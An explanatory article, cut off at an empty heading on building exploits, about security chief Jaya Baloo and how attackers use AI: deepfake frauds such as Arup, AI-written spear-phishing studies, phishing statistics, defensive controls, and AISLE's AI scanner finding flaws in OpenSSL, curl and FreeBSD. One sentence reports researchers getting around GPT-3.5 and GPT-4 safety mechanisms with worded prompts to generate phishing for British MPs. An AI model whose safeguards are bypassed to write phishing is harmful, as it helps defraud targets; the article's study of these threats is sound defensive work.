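# Jaya Baloo on attackers' use of AI: deepfakes, phishing and faster exploitation

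## Baloo's career and the threats of the Avast years, 2019 to early 2023

Jaya Baloo has run security for a telecom operator, an antivirus company and a vendor of threat-detection software, and later co-founded a company whose AI finds and repairs flaws in programs. She first became a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for an organisation's security, in 2012, about a decade before generative AI came into wide use. Attackers can use generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound, video or code on request, to write a fraudulent email, imitate a colleague's voice or work out how to break into a program. It is harder to say how much it has changed what attackers do, and the years before it spread provide a baseline.

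Baloo was born in India, grew up in New York and had lived in the Netherlands for 25 years when IT Brew's *Rapid7's new CSO Jaya Baloo on her cybersecurity philosophy* profiled her in 2023. She started out working on networks. Dark Reading's *Jaya Baloo* lists a technical security post at France Telecom and one at Verizon, where she led a practice in lawful interception, the tapping of a network under a warrant. She then spent seven years as CISO of KPN, the largest telecom operator in the Netherlands. Avast (2019) announced in July that she would become its CISO on 1 October. In March 2023 she moved to Rapid7 as chief security officer, a job that covered both the company's own defences and dealings with customers (Mitchell, 2023, *Rapid7 appoints Jaya Baloo as Chief Security Officer*).

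Baloo next co-founded AISLE, which came out of stealth in October 2025 (AISLE, 2025). ISC2's *Dr. Jaya Baloo* lists her as the company's chief operating officer and CISO. McLauchlan's *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (2026) lists her co-founders as Ondřej Vlček, a former chief executive of Avast, and Stanislav Fort, who had worked at Anthropic and DeepMind. The Canadian AI developer Cohere completed its purchase of AISLE in November 2026 and made Baloo its CISO.

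Avast, Rapid7 and AISLE all sell security products, so Baloo's warnings and remedies come with a commercial interest. In early 2022, on the Modern CTO Podcast's *Defending the Antivirus Authority with Jaya Baloo, CISO at Avast*, she recommended that ordinary people protect themselves with, among other things, a good antivirus program and a good VPN (an encrypted connection to a network), both of which Avast sold. Most of her advice costs nothing, though, and she was giving it before she worked for a security vendor. In a 2018 interview, Cyber Security Dispatch's *From One CISO to Another, Get Back to the Basics*, she said customers need never buy KPN's security services "if you just have the basics in order", and she complained that the industry sells by spreading fear.

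### How a simple attack works

A criminal who wants money from a mid-sized manufacturer first finds out who runs finance, who pays the invoices and what the company has announced lately. An AI model can collect and summarise this in minutes, when it might otherwise take an afternoon. The criminal then poses as the finance director and emails a clerk in accounts a link to a copy of the company's login page. This is phishing, which means posing as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, money or access. It is also spear phishing, because the criminal wrote the email for a particular person. AI also saves time in writing the email, especially for someone who writes the clerk's language badly or wants to send a thousand such messages, each different.

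If the clerk hesitates, the criminal might phone using a deepfake of the director's voice. A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video that imitates a real person. AI does more than save time here, because without it the criminal would need a talented mimic. By early 2025, a free tool needed only about a minute of recorded speech to copy a voice convincingly, as Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security, explained in ICAEW's *How to guard against voice cloning and deepfake scams* (2025).

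The criminal can also attack the software instead of the clerk. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or method that turns the flaw into a working attack. Many known vulnerabilities have a numbered entry, called a CVE, in a public catalogue. The software's maker usually issues a patch, and the criminal then tries to attack customers before they install it. The time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure or patch and its first known use in an attack; it is negative when the attack comes first. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone finds or attacks it. AI could help attackers find flaws and write exploits faster.

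Once inside, criminals move from machine to machine, looking for passwords and wider permissions. AI could help by reading through what they find. The last step, getting the money out, still requires someone with authority to pay and a bank account to receive it.

### Two break-ins without AI

Baloo repeatedly discusses two intrusions in her interviews. SiliconANGLE's *Rapid7's security chief Jaya Baloo* (2023) reported that she counts both as career highlights because they forced separate teams to work together on security.

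KPN discovered the first on 20 January 2012. *KPN (Dutch Telecommunications company) Hack* (Hofman, 2012) reports that the company told the authorities only a week later, when its efforts to fix the problem had failed and the attackers still had access. In the version Baloo gave Cyber Security Dispatch, a teenager got in through one unpatched vulnerability on the outer edge of KPN's network and moved from one vulnerable machine to the next until he controlled about 300 systems, but did nothing destructive with them.

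Some details of the story are doubtful. Baloo remembers a 15-year-old, but *Multinational swoop nets two hackers* (2012) and Thales' *Precocious Hacker Finds Big Trouble* (2012) both say the arrested suspect was 17. SiliconANGLE reports that Baloo was three months into the job when the attack came, but Via Satellite's *KPN CISO Examines the Cyber Threat* says KPN hired her later that year. The later date is more likely, because Thales reported in April 2012 that KPN would hire a chief security officer in response to the breach. Thales also mentioned an allegation that the teenager had sold user data through a website, which does not fit well with Baloo's description of an intruder who only wanted control. The Dutch regulator ACM found that KPN had not adequately protected customer data before the hack and fined it 364,000 euros.

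The episode left Baloo preoccupied with speed. She told Via Satellite that a high-risk vulnerability known on Monday should be patched preferably within 24 hours, not left open for 180 days to fit a release cycle. Her example was WannaCry, the ransomware that hit the Spanish operator Telefónica in 2017. KPN had installed Microsoft's patch quickly and had no infections. She also described what she calls the security rollercoaster, in which budgets rise sharply after an incident and fall again once the board loses interest. Her concern about delays in fixing known flaws predates generative AI by years.

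The second intrusion was a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker breaks into a supplier to reach its customers, often by hiding malicious code in a legitimate update. Avast had already suffered one in 2017, when attackers got malware into CCleaner, a Windows clean-up tool whose maker Avast had just bought, and infected updates went out to 2.27 million users. Dark Reading's *Avast Foils Another CCleaner Attack* recounted that the attackers then chose about 20 machines for a second infection, with Microsoft, Google and Sony among the targets.

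In 2019 someone tried again, and the earliest traces date from 14 May. The attacker entered Avast's network with stolen VPN credentials, through an old profile that did not require two-factor authentication, then used an exploit to gain wider permissions and copied the company's Active Directory, its central register of accounts and access rights. Avast's systems had raised an alert, but staff dismissed it as a false alarm. They recognised the intrusion on 23 September, about a week before Baloo's first day.

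Baloo told the Modern CTO Podcast that the week before she started at Avast, her future colleagues called her, wanting to bring in an outside forensics firm. She thought they were overreacting until she heard them out. Avast then let the intruder continue for a while to learn how far the compromise went, which she conceded is not standard practice. She believed the intruder wanted Avast's code-signing keys, the cryptographic credentials that prove an update is genuine. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that Avast stopped CCleaner downloads in September to check the code and released a clean, re-signed version on 15 October. Baloo wrote at the time that CCleaner's users were "protected and unaffected".

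The attacker's identity is less certain. ARY News' *Avast says target of cyber-security attack* carried a statement from the Czech counterintelligence service that the data so far pointed to China, while Avast said it did not know who was responsible. By 2022, Baloo was describing the attacker as state-sponsored and saying the agencies involved were fairly confident it was China.

Neither break-in needed generative AI. A missing patch let the teenager into KPN, and a login without a second factor let a far more capable group into Avast. AI may not have helped the second group much either, because saving time on writing exploits is of little use to an attacker who is deliberately moving slowly. Avast said the intruder had been at work for more than four months and had advanced with exceptional caution to avoid detection.

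### The voice-clone fraud of 2019

Deepfake crime existed on a small scale when Baloo joined Avast. In 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from a man he believed to be the chief executive of its German parent. The caller asked for a payment to an account in Hungary to close an acquisition, and the British executive sent 220,000 euros. The money went straight on to Mexico and then to several other places. ICAEW, the accountants' body, says this is considered the first case of its kind.

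The evidence that AI made the voice is thin. The case became public only through Euler Hermes, the parent company's insurer, which withheld the names of the companies and the executives. ICAEW's account mentions no recording of the call or forensic examination, and every fact in it is also consistent with a good human mimic. An insurer has reason to find out how a client lost money, so its view is some evidence, but outsiders have had no way to check it.

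A much larger and better-documented fraud followed in early 2020. A bank branch manager in the United Arab Emirates took a call apparently from a director at head office, again about an acquisition, and complied with a request to transfer $35 million. An Emirati investigation later found that the criminals had cloned the director's voice. They had also sent fake emails naming a lawyer who would coordinate the deal, so the cloned voice was one part of a fairly conventional swindle.

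Two cases were too few to be a crime wave, and specialists at the time still saw the threat as a future one. In August 2020, Bateman wrote in *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* that the next big financial crime "might" involve deepfakes. The best-known example, the video-call fraud against the engineering firm Arup, did not happen until 2024.

### What Baloo warned about at Avast

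A search of Baloo's talks, podcasts and articles from the Avast years found no statements about deepfakes, the 2019 fraud or attackers' use of AI. Her main topic was quantum computing.

Baloo was already warning about quantum computers at KPN, before she joined Avast. In Intelligent CISO's *Jaya Baloo, CISO at KPN Telecom, on the cyberthreats of the future*, she named the unequal spread of good security around the world as the biggest threat facing organisations, and said quantum computers were likely to make it worse. She explains that they threaten public-key cryptography, which protects bank transactions and much other traffic. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to compute in one direction and very hard to reverse, and a large enough quantum computer could reverse them quickly. Attackers can record encrypted traffic today and read it once such a machine exists, so she thinks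 preparations cannot wait. She recommends longer keys for now, quantum key distribution on selected links, and a move to new algorithms designed to resist quantum attack. In January 2021 she was a guest on the podcast episode "The Future of Quantum Security", listed in Podpage's *Jaya Baloo*, and in the 2022 Modern CTO conversation she discussed the subject at length after the host raised it.

Baloo next discussed software supply chains, unsurprisingly given how her job at Avast began. Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a free logging library used by companies everywhere, had become public in December 2021. She told the Modern CTO Podcast that modern infrastructure depends on open-source code that unpaid volunteers maintain as best they can and that its users know almost nothing about. She said defenders can protect these dependencies only as far as they understand them, and that they currently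 do not see them well.

The other surviving sources from these years cover the ordinary work of a security chief. Avast (2020) announced a March 2020 talk on how to secure a company that secures others, including its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. During the pandemic, Bizcommunity reported Baloo's warning that phishing emails were among the biggest methods of attack, at a time when hospitals were also under attack. This is the closest she comes in these years to the later debate about AI-written phishing, though the warning as reported is about conventional phishing.

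AI comes up once in the whole Modern CTO transcript, near the end, when Baloo lists it with biotechnology among the advances that cheer her up. Her colleagues at Avast said more about it. Verdict featured Galina Alperovich, a machine-learning researcher there, in a piece on deepfakes, and Avast's chief technology officer told Verdict that both attackers and defenders were taking up AI. Nothing shows whether Baloo shared their views. Much of what she said in those years was at conferences and on podcasts, and only some of it exists in writing, so the lack of a statement is weak evidence about what she thought. It does suggest that attackers' use of AI was, at most, a minor theme for her. Even in IT Brew's profile, published after she had moved to Rapid7 and when ChatGPT was already in wide use, she talks about compliance, penetration testing and the habit of building software first and securing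 it later, with no mention of AI.

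## AI-written phishing and deepfake fraud in the Rapid7 years, 2023 to 2025

Little of what Baloo said about AI while she was at Rapid7 survives in text, and some of it survives only in other people's summaries. In October 2023, Raynel (2023) reported in *Titans of Tech* that she thought AI was becoming more important in cybersecurity because AI techniques had become so accessible. This is a reporter's paraphrase, and it is about cybersecurity in general rather than attackers.

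On phishing training, Baloo told SiliconANGLE in August 2023 that "doing annual training isn't the right way". She wanted a continuous effort that was "more tangible to our users". AI did not come up, so her advice was about phishing in general.

She also defended what she calls professional paranoia, telling IT Brew in July 2023 that everyone who works in security has it and that it is "a good thing". She repeated the idea on 21 May 2024 at Take Command, an online conference that Rapid7 organised, where her panel discussed phishing and deepfakes. Rapid7's *Takeaways From The Take Command Summit* (2024) attributes the striking remarks about AI to another panellist, Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security and breaks into companies with their permission. Tobac said she used AI tools in eight attacks out of ten and could run a live deepfake during a video call. The same summary reports Baloo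 as saying that roughly 45% of data breaches come from cloud problems such as misconfigurations. It condenses half an hour into a few lines, so she may have said more about deepfakes than it includes.

The most promising source is a podcast episode of 25 June 2025, "Jaya Baloo on the Future of Cyber Threats and Human Trust", in Singularity University's *Possible Futures Podcast* (2025). By then Baloo had left Rapid7 for an AI security startup still in stealth, presumably AISLE. The publisher lists deepfakes, digital trust and AI-assisted attacks among the episode's subjects, and suggests that the biggest vulnerability may be human rather than technological. A search found no transcript, so it is unclear what Baloo herself argued about deepfakes.

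Baloo's statements from these years are therefore mostly advice to teach people continuously and to stay suspicious. How much that advice helps depends on how convincing the fakes have become.

### How a language model changes phishing

Companies have long taught staff to look for spelling and grammar mistakes, as the Cloud Security Alliance notes, but a chatbot produces text without them. Munk (2023) wrote in the Wall Street Journal article *How Hackers Can Up Their Game by Using ChatGPT* that AI also lowers language barriers, which helps a scammer pass for a colleague or relative. According to *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), by the United Nations' crime research institute, UNICRI, criminals no longer need design or programming skills either, because a chatbot can also produce the images and the fake website.

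Attackers can also use AI to tailor messages to the target. UNICRI describes messages that refer to the victim's online history. In *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake* (Brice, 2024), Assaf Keren, chief security officer of the software company Qualtrics, describes an attacker who trained an AI on transcripts of a company's earnings calls, then used it to write to the finance staff in the style of one of their executives. Listed companies routinely publish such transcripts, so the attacker did not need to break into a system to get them.

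Heiding and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested how well AI-written spear phishing works on people. They built a tool that gathered information about each target, drew up a profile of what that person might fall for, and wrote and sent the email. They divided 101 participants into four groups and counted how many in each clicked the link.

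| Email the group received | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Fully automated AI | 54% |
| AI with a human in the loop | 56% |

The sample is small. If the groups were about equal, each had about 25 people, and a true click rate anywhere from about 35% to 72% could easily have produced the 54%. The AI may therefore have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. The gap between the tailored emails and the control is too large to be chance, but it measures the value of a well-made, tailored email, which the human experts also produced. A click is also only the first step, since the victim still has to type in a password or approve a payment.

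The important difference is cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an average click is worth $10 to a criminal. At these click rates, an arbitrary email earns $1.20 per recipient and a tailored one $5.40, so tailoring adds $4.20. If a person spends $10 worth of time researching and writing each email, tailoring loses money, and the criminal will save it for targets whose clicks are worth far more. If software does the work for a few cents, tailoring every email is profitable. On this reasoning, AI matters less to the finance director, whom criminals already had reason to research, than to the many employees who previously received only generic messages.

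*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a larger study, of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-generated emails that came from inside the organisation worked as well as ones by communications professionals. This is much stronger evidence of parity than 101 participants can give, though again it doesn't show that AI-generated emails work better. The paper also describes an earlier project that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to generate messages for 600 members of the British Parliament, after getting around the models' safety mechanisms with carefully worded prompts.

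It is less clear whether AI helps the defence as much. Heiding and colleagues also asked language models to judge the intention behind emails, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored well above 90% while rarely flagging legitimate ones. It caught several messages that had looked harmless to people. But the 2026 paper on phishing websites cites a result in which ordinary email filters and detectors based on language models both proved inadequate against attacks that an AI agent had rephrased. Both findings can hold, because a detector can do well on a fixed set of emails and badly once an attacker rewrites them to get past it, which is closer to the conditions a mail filter works under.

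### Why a rise in phishing does not show that AI caused it

Beyond these experiments, people often turn to security companies' counts of phishing to see what criminals have done with AI. One of them, SlashNext, found that phishing emails rose 1,265% in the year or so after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Security Boulevard's *SlashNext*. SlashNext's chief executive said the timing "is not a coincidence". By mid-2024 the company put the rise in malicious emails since ChatGPT's release at 4,151%, as MediaPost reported. McKinsey's *Phishing with AI is cybersecurity's new hook* gives a much smaller rise of 138% since the same release, but for detected phishing sites. One site can serve a great many emails, so the size of the increase depends heavily on which is counted.

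None of these counts shows whether AI wrote the messages. A security company will find more phishing if it gains customers, scans more kinds of traffic or improves its filters. Criminals can also send more phishing without AI, because sending one template to a million addresses was already cheap. AI's clearest advantage is in tailoring messages to their recipients, which a count of emails doesn't measure.

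The timing argument is weak too. Munk cites a count by Zscaler, another security company, in which phishing attacks grew almost 50% in 2022. ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year, so it can't explain most of the growth. Attackers were also making more use of techniques that don't require a language model. Recorded Future (2024) found that between late 2023 and early 2024 they increasingly put QR codes in phishing emails to executives, and that they had begun to use an Amazon notification service to automate fraudulent text messages.

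Still, Recorded Future judged that criminals' use of AI to write credible, error-free messages was "almost certainly increasing", and SlashNext's researchers also looked at how criminals discussed and used chatbots on the dark web. A percentage rise since ChatGPT's release isn't enough to estimate AI's share of the increase. For that, someone would have to take comparable samples of phishing from before and after November 2022, work out which messages a model wrote, and check whether those messages deceived more people.

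### The Arup fraud

In one well-documented case of deepfake fraud, criminals stole about $25 million from the British engineering firm Arup in early 2024 through an employee in its Hong Kong office. The employee first received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer, and Hong Kong police said the employee suspected phishing.

He had been right to be suspicious, but he then joined a video call that convinced him. The chief financial officer and several colleagues on the call were all simulations, yet he later said he had recognised every one of them, down to their voices and office backgrounds, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

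After the call he sent $25.6 million in 15 transactions, according to Trend Micro's *AI Voice Cloning* (2026). The Ghana Report's *Deepfake attack* says the money went to five bank accounts. TRG International (2025) reports that the fraud came to light when the employee contacted Arup's UK headquarters, and that the criminals had not breached any of the company's systems.

The employee would have prevented the fraud if, before the first transfer, he had ended the call and rung the chief financial officer or headquarters on a number he already had. The same check exposed the fraud, but only after the transfers had begun. In its guidance on the case, Trend Micro warns against trusting a phone number in the emailed instructions or a video invitation from the person asking for money, because the criminal controls both. It also suggests agreeing on a verification word, keeping a fixed list of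 contacts, and telling staff explicitly that they may question a request that seems to come from the chief executive.

A second approver would have helped only if that person had checked independently, because anyone who joined the same call would have seen the same faces. Each of the 15 payments was also a chance to stop. A rule that held large first payments to unfamiliar accounts until someone had called back could have limited the loss even after the deception had worked.

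The same pattern appears in People Matters' *Beware! Global firm almost lost $500K to deepfake AI scam*, which describes a finance director who received a WhatsApp message from a supposed chief financial officer. The message announced a video conference two days later about a restructuring and told the director to speak to a legal partner. The Emirati bank fraud of 2020 also included an invented role for a lawyer. All these cases use an old story about a senior person, a confidential deal and a reason not to ask around, which the deepfake makes harder to doubt.

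Outsiders can't easily judge how good the Arup fakes were. The description of the call comes from the employee, who had a strong reason to call them convincing. Tobac's remark that she can run a deepfake live on a call makes the account plausible. Keren told Brice that his own demonstration video of Qualtrics's president cost $20, and that he could have made it for free with more effort. He also said that two years earlier security people had known the technology could do this but weren't seeing it in real attacks, and that by December 2024 they saw it "all the time".

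### What deepfake fraud costs

One $25 million fraud is little evidence of the total lost to deepfakes, and a search found no official count. The FBI's figure of $16.6 billion for the United States in 2024, cited by Trend Micro, covers cybercrime losses of every kind. In January 2026 the European Banking Authority, the European Union's banking regulator, warned consumers in *Online financiële fraude en scams in een artificiële intelligentie wereld* (2026) that AI has made existing frauds smarter and harder to recognise. The warning mentions imitated voices and videos of bankers, friends and relatives, but doesn't measure how often criminals use them.

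The available loss estimates come from companies with a commercial interest. Resemble AI, a voice technology company, put worldwide deepfake losses at more than $200 million in the first quarter of 2025, a figure that Fordham University repeated in its account of a security conference. Trend Micro put losses to AI-powered voice phishing at $5 million for all of 2025. The first figure is more than 40 times the second and covers only three months, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because deepfakes include much besides voice phishing.

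Estimates of deepfake fraud losses could be too low or too high. A victim may never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic, and a company may prefer to keep quiet. But victims and insurers can also blame a deepfake without proof, as may have happened in the voice-clone case of 2019. If Resemble AI's figure is right and losses continued at that rate all year, they would total about $800 million worldwide, a twentieth of the FBI's 2024 total for the United States alone. Deepfake fraud would then be serious but still a small part of online crime.

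### Training, and controls that do not depend on spotting a fake

Baloo's criticism of annual training has good experimental support, though her alternative has less. In a randomised trial reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. They found no significant relationship between whether employees had recently completed their compulsory annual training and whether they fell for the simulations.

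The trial also tested training that appears when someone clicks a simulated phishing link. This is much closer to what Baloo recommended, since it recurs through the year and concerns a mistake the person has just made. It lowered the failure rate by only about two percentage points, and most people spent very little time on the material. Baloo never described a particular programme, so a better one might do more. But the result is evidence that making training more frequent and concrete will not be enough, and the trial was not designed to test the individually tailored emails that AI makes easy to produce.

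Training people to spot deepfakes looks no more promising. Fortune (2024) suggested asking a person on a video call to turn their head, since the fake may distort in profile. That may catch a poor fake, but the developers of deepfake tools can fix any flaw that becomes well known. SANS, a security training organisation, advises people to ask whether the request makes sense in context instead of looking for technical mistakes. This is better advice, and close to Baloo's professional paranoia. The Arup employee, though, had asked himself that question and rightly doubted the request, but he lacked a procedure that required him to act on his doubt, whatever he then saw on the screen.

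Calling back on a known number is such a procedure. It works equally well however convincing the fake is, because nobody has to judge the voice or the face. But a criminal who has taken over the executive's real phone may answer the call, and staff will skip the check if their managers resent it. So the rule has to apply to every large payment or change of bank details, and the chief executive has to accept it.

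The equivalent defense against password theft is a login that a fake page can't capture. Ordinary two-factor authentication doesn't provide this. Recorded Future describes attacks in which the victim types a password and a one-time code into a fake page, and the criminal immediately passes both to the real site to log in. With a passkey or hardware security key, the device uses a stored secret key to sign a challenge from the website, and the browser ties that signature to the site's true address. The device has no matching key for a lookalike address, so even a completely deceived employee can't give the criminal a usable login.

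Passkeys and callback rules for payments protect against different attacks. A passkey would not have helped Arup, where the employee made the transfers himself, and a callback rule does not protect someone who types a password into a fake page. Baloo dealt with stolen credentials at Avast, where an intruder used them to get in through a profile that did not require a second factor. Training still helps, mainly by getting people to follow the procedure and report what they see. It is a weaker defence when it depends on staff recognising good fakes, which gets harder every year.

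## AI that finds and exploits software flaws, 2025 and 2026

Baloo has said far more about software flaws than about phishing or deepfakes, and she can cite results in this area. AISLE set out to shorten the delays in fixing known flaws, which had troubled her since her time at KPN. Scanning tools need an update before they can detect a new vulnerability, and then colleagues have to agree on whether it is real and whether fixing it will break something else. Baloo recalled on the podcast Open Source Security in 2026 that when her co-founder Stanislav Fort offered to build a new scanner as well, she told him nobody needed one. She said security chiefs were fed up with tools that added to a backlog they couldn't clear.

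Fort built it anyway. It raised fewer false alarms than the tools Baloo had complained about, and it found flaws that "everybody else was missing", which she said terrified her. Her fear makes sense, because false alarms waste a security team's time, but an attacker with a better scanner could exploit the real flaws that other scanners miss.

### How AISLE's system works

The system is a chain of AI agents (language models that carry out a task in several steps), each with its own role. One looks for flaws. Others look for reasons its findings might be wrong, test whether the flaw is real, write a fix and check that the fix works. AISLE proposes a change to the code only after these steps. Ordinary rule-based software does some of the work. Baloo says AISLE never relies too heavily on any single model. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*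 (2026), it combines proprietary models with open-source ones that it has trained on its own security expertise.

Having a second agent challenge the first one's reports matters because flaws are rare. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions produces about 200 false alarms, so fewer than one report in twenty is real. If a second agent throws out 90% of the false alarms and mistakenly discards one real flaw, 8 real flaws and 20 false alarms remain. Trying to trigger each reported flaw in the running program can then remove most of the remaining false alarms. This only works if the agents make different mistakes, so it makes sense to use several models and start them from different places, as Baloo says AISLE does.

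The programmers who maintain an open-source project receive a report with the location of the flaw, a suggested fix and, where possible, code that demonstrates the problem. Baloo said AISLE's staff were so sceptical of the earliest results that they also checked them by hand.

### The OpenSSL and curl results

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and experts have audited it for more than two decades. On 27 January 2026 its maintainers announced twelve new vulnerabilities, all of which AISLE had reported during the previous autumn and winter (Fort, 2026, *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*). Three had entered the code between 1998 and 2000. OpenSSL rated one of the twelve High because a remote attacker might be able to use it, and people soon published exploits for it online. The maintainers accepted patches that AISLE's system had written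 for five of the vulnerabilities.

OpenSSL's chief technology officer publicly confirmed that all twelve reports came from AISLE and praised their quality. This is good evidence, because maintainers are short of time and have good reason to reject doubtful reports. AISLE also lists five of the seven vulnerabilities in OpenSSL's April 2026 release as its own discoveries.

AISLE found flaws faster in curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. On Monday 24 August 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Neither OpenAI's Codex Security nor Mythos, an Anthropic model with a reputation for hacking, could find any more. Baloo recalled that AISLE reworked its scanner on Tuesday, sent in reports on Wednesday and had eight CVEs by Thursday, but she stressed that her account was rough.

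The records give a lower number than Baloo's. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, counts 29 reports and six CVEs. All six are among the ten announced on 2 September in *[SECURITY ADVISORIES] curl 8.22.0* (Stenberg, 2026). Fort reported three of them on the Monday, before the rework that Baloo remembers, two on the Wednesday and one on the Thursday. Two of curl's advisories, *CVE-2026-80231* (2026) and *CVE-2026-82208* (2026), confirm the earliest and latest dates. Baloo may have included flaws that curl had yet to publish. *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* (Stenberg, 2026) says that most of the reports still in the queue came from AISLE, and that some of the queued reports were already known to be real.

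Finding six vulnerabilities in four days is striking, since other AI tools had just searched the same code. But curl rated all six Low, and Fort is generous to AISLE when he sums up its contest with the frontier labs as "six to zero". Mythos had found nothing further, but only after curl's maintainers had spent months fixing what it and other tools reported. Fort's post doesn't name the models AISLE used or give the amount of computing involved, so the result is evidence for AISLE's system as a whole and not for small models.

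A few weeks later, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find one of the worst curl flaws in a long time. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts that a malicious server could in principle use the flaw to run code on a victim's machine, though a crash was much more likely. The curl project rated its severity High and fixed it in October. A count of CVEs over one week in August is therefore a poor guide to which company has the better tool.

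### Does AISLE rarely raise a false alarm?

Baloo puts the false-positive rate of the reports AISLE sends to maintainers at zero, or perhaps 1%. Maintainers' accounts support her on the reports' quality but don't include a false-positive rate. Of the 29 curl reports, 23 had not become CVEs by 2 September. Those 23 aren't necessarily wrong, since some were still waiting for review and others may describe ordinary bugs. Even if all 29 prove to be real flaws, the sample is too small to establish a rate of 1%, because a scanner with a 10% false-positive rate would have about a 5% chance of producing 29 correct reports.

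The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a false positive. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues accepted five as vulnerabilities and 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs and one was completely wrong. The rate is 9% if only those four count as false positives, and 89% if the 36 ordinary bugs also count. Baloo didn't say which definition she meant, and AISLE deliberately reports ordinary bugs too.

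Such accuracy used to be rarer. curl closed its bug bounty because it received so many worthless AI-written reports, but Stenberg wrote that these had practically disappeared since spring 2026. By then, his problem was the large number of good reports.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the FreeBSD flaw

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected organisations, for securing important software. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser on its own. Anthropic's main example was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied a credential from the network into a fixed 128-byte space without checking that it fitted. Part of the space already held other data and the credential could be 400 bytes long, so about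 300 bytes could spill into neighbouring memory, and an attacker could use this overflow to take over the machine.

Baloo is more impressed by the engineering around the model than by the model itself. She told Open Source Security that AISLE had found the same flaw with "GPT Nano", which she described as the smallest model available, by splitting the codebase into pieces that the model could handle.

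AISLE's own posts support a narrower version of this. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight models the flawed function by itself and explained where its input came from. All eight found the flaw. A critic then gave one of them the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort reran the test with both versions. The six models he ran three times on each version were right in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but in only 6 of 18 on the repaired code. The first result is weak evidence of skill, because a program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have been right every time on the flawed code.

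The result Baloo described came a week later. For *System Over Model*, Fort built a simple scanner in which a cheap model, gpt-5.4-nano by default, writes a security briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then challenges its own findings over several rounds. AISLE published the scanner's code for anyone to use, but gpt-5.4-nano is closed and available only through OpenAI's paid service. Baloo's account does not clearly separate the two. Fort also tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and some did as well or better.

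| Correct answers out of three | Function alone, flawed | Function alone, repaired | Whole file with scanner, flawed | Whole file with scanner, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B (open-weight) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| gpt-5.4-nano (closed) | not tested | not tested | 2 | 3 |

GPT-OSS-20B's results are the best evidence for Baloo's argument. By itself, the model raised a false alarm on the repaired function every time. Inside the scanner it never did, but it missed the flaw once. The model was the same in both tests, so the scanner probably caused the difference. However, three runs are very few, and Fort scored only whether the model reported this particular flaw, so any other false alarms in the file weren't counted.

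In these tests, the models were given the full 1,653-line file containing the flaw and didn't have to find it among the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel. Fort replies that the scanner treats every file separately, so it would detect the flaw just as well while scanning the whole kernel. That is true of detection, but someone would still have to separate the real flaw from the other alarms.

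In a separate experiment, Fort scanned the whole kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and AISLE examined the 30 to 40 most promising using stronger coding assistants. Several were real, unfixed bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. The scan is good evidence that a small model can find new flaws in a large codebase. It couldn't have rediscovered Mythos's flaw in up-to-date code, because FreeBSD had published its advisory on 26 March.

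The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that recognising a flaw when shown the right piece of code is much easier than finding it. It cites an experiment by Semgrep, a company that makes code scanners. Semgrep gave several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the files that contained the FreeBSD flaw and a subtler one in OpenBSD, a related system, and told them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

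In AISLE's scanner, GPT-5.4 detected the FreeBSD flaw three times out of three. The contrast suggests that instructions and review steps matter a great deal, as Baloo argues. But Fort wrote his scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw and tuned its prompts for this general kind of memory error, so he might have done less well without knowing the answer. The OpenBSD flaw is a harder test. Only one of eight small models identified the whole problem, even with a hint in the prompt. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar independently ran AISLE's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models, and both at first appeared to miss the FreeBSD flaw.

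AISLE's best reply is its record of finding previously unknown flaws. Fort answered the essay by pointing to vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in curl and FreeBSD after Mythos was "done" with them. By AISLE's count, it and Anthropic each had three FreeBSD CVEs in the spring of 2026. Nobody had pointed AISLE to those flaws, which resolves the objection for its full system. They don't show that a very small model would have been enough, because the full system can also use large ones.

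### Building a working exploit

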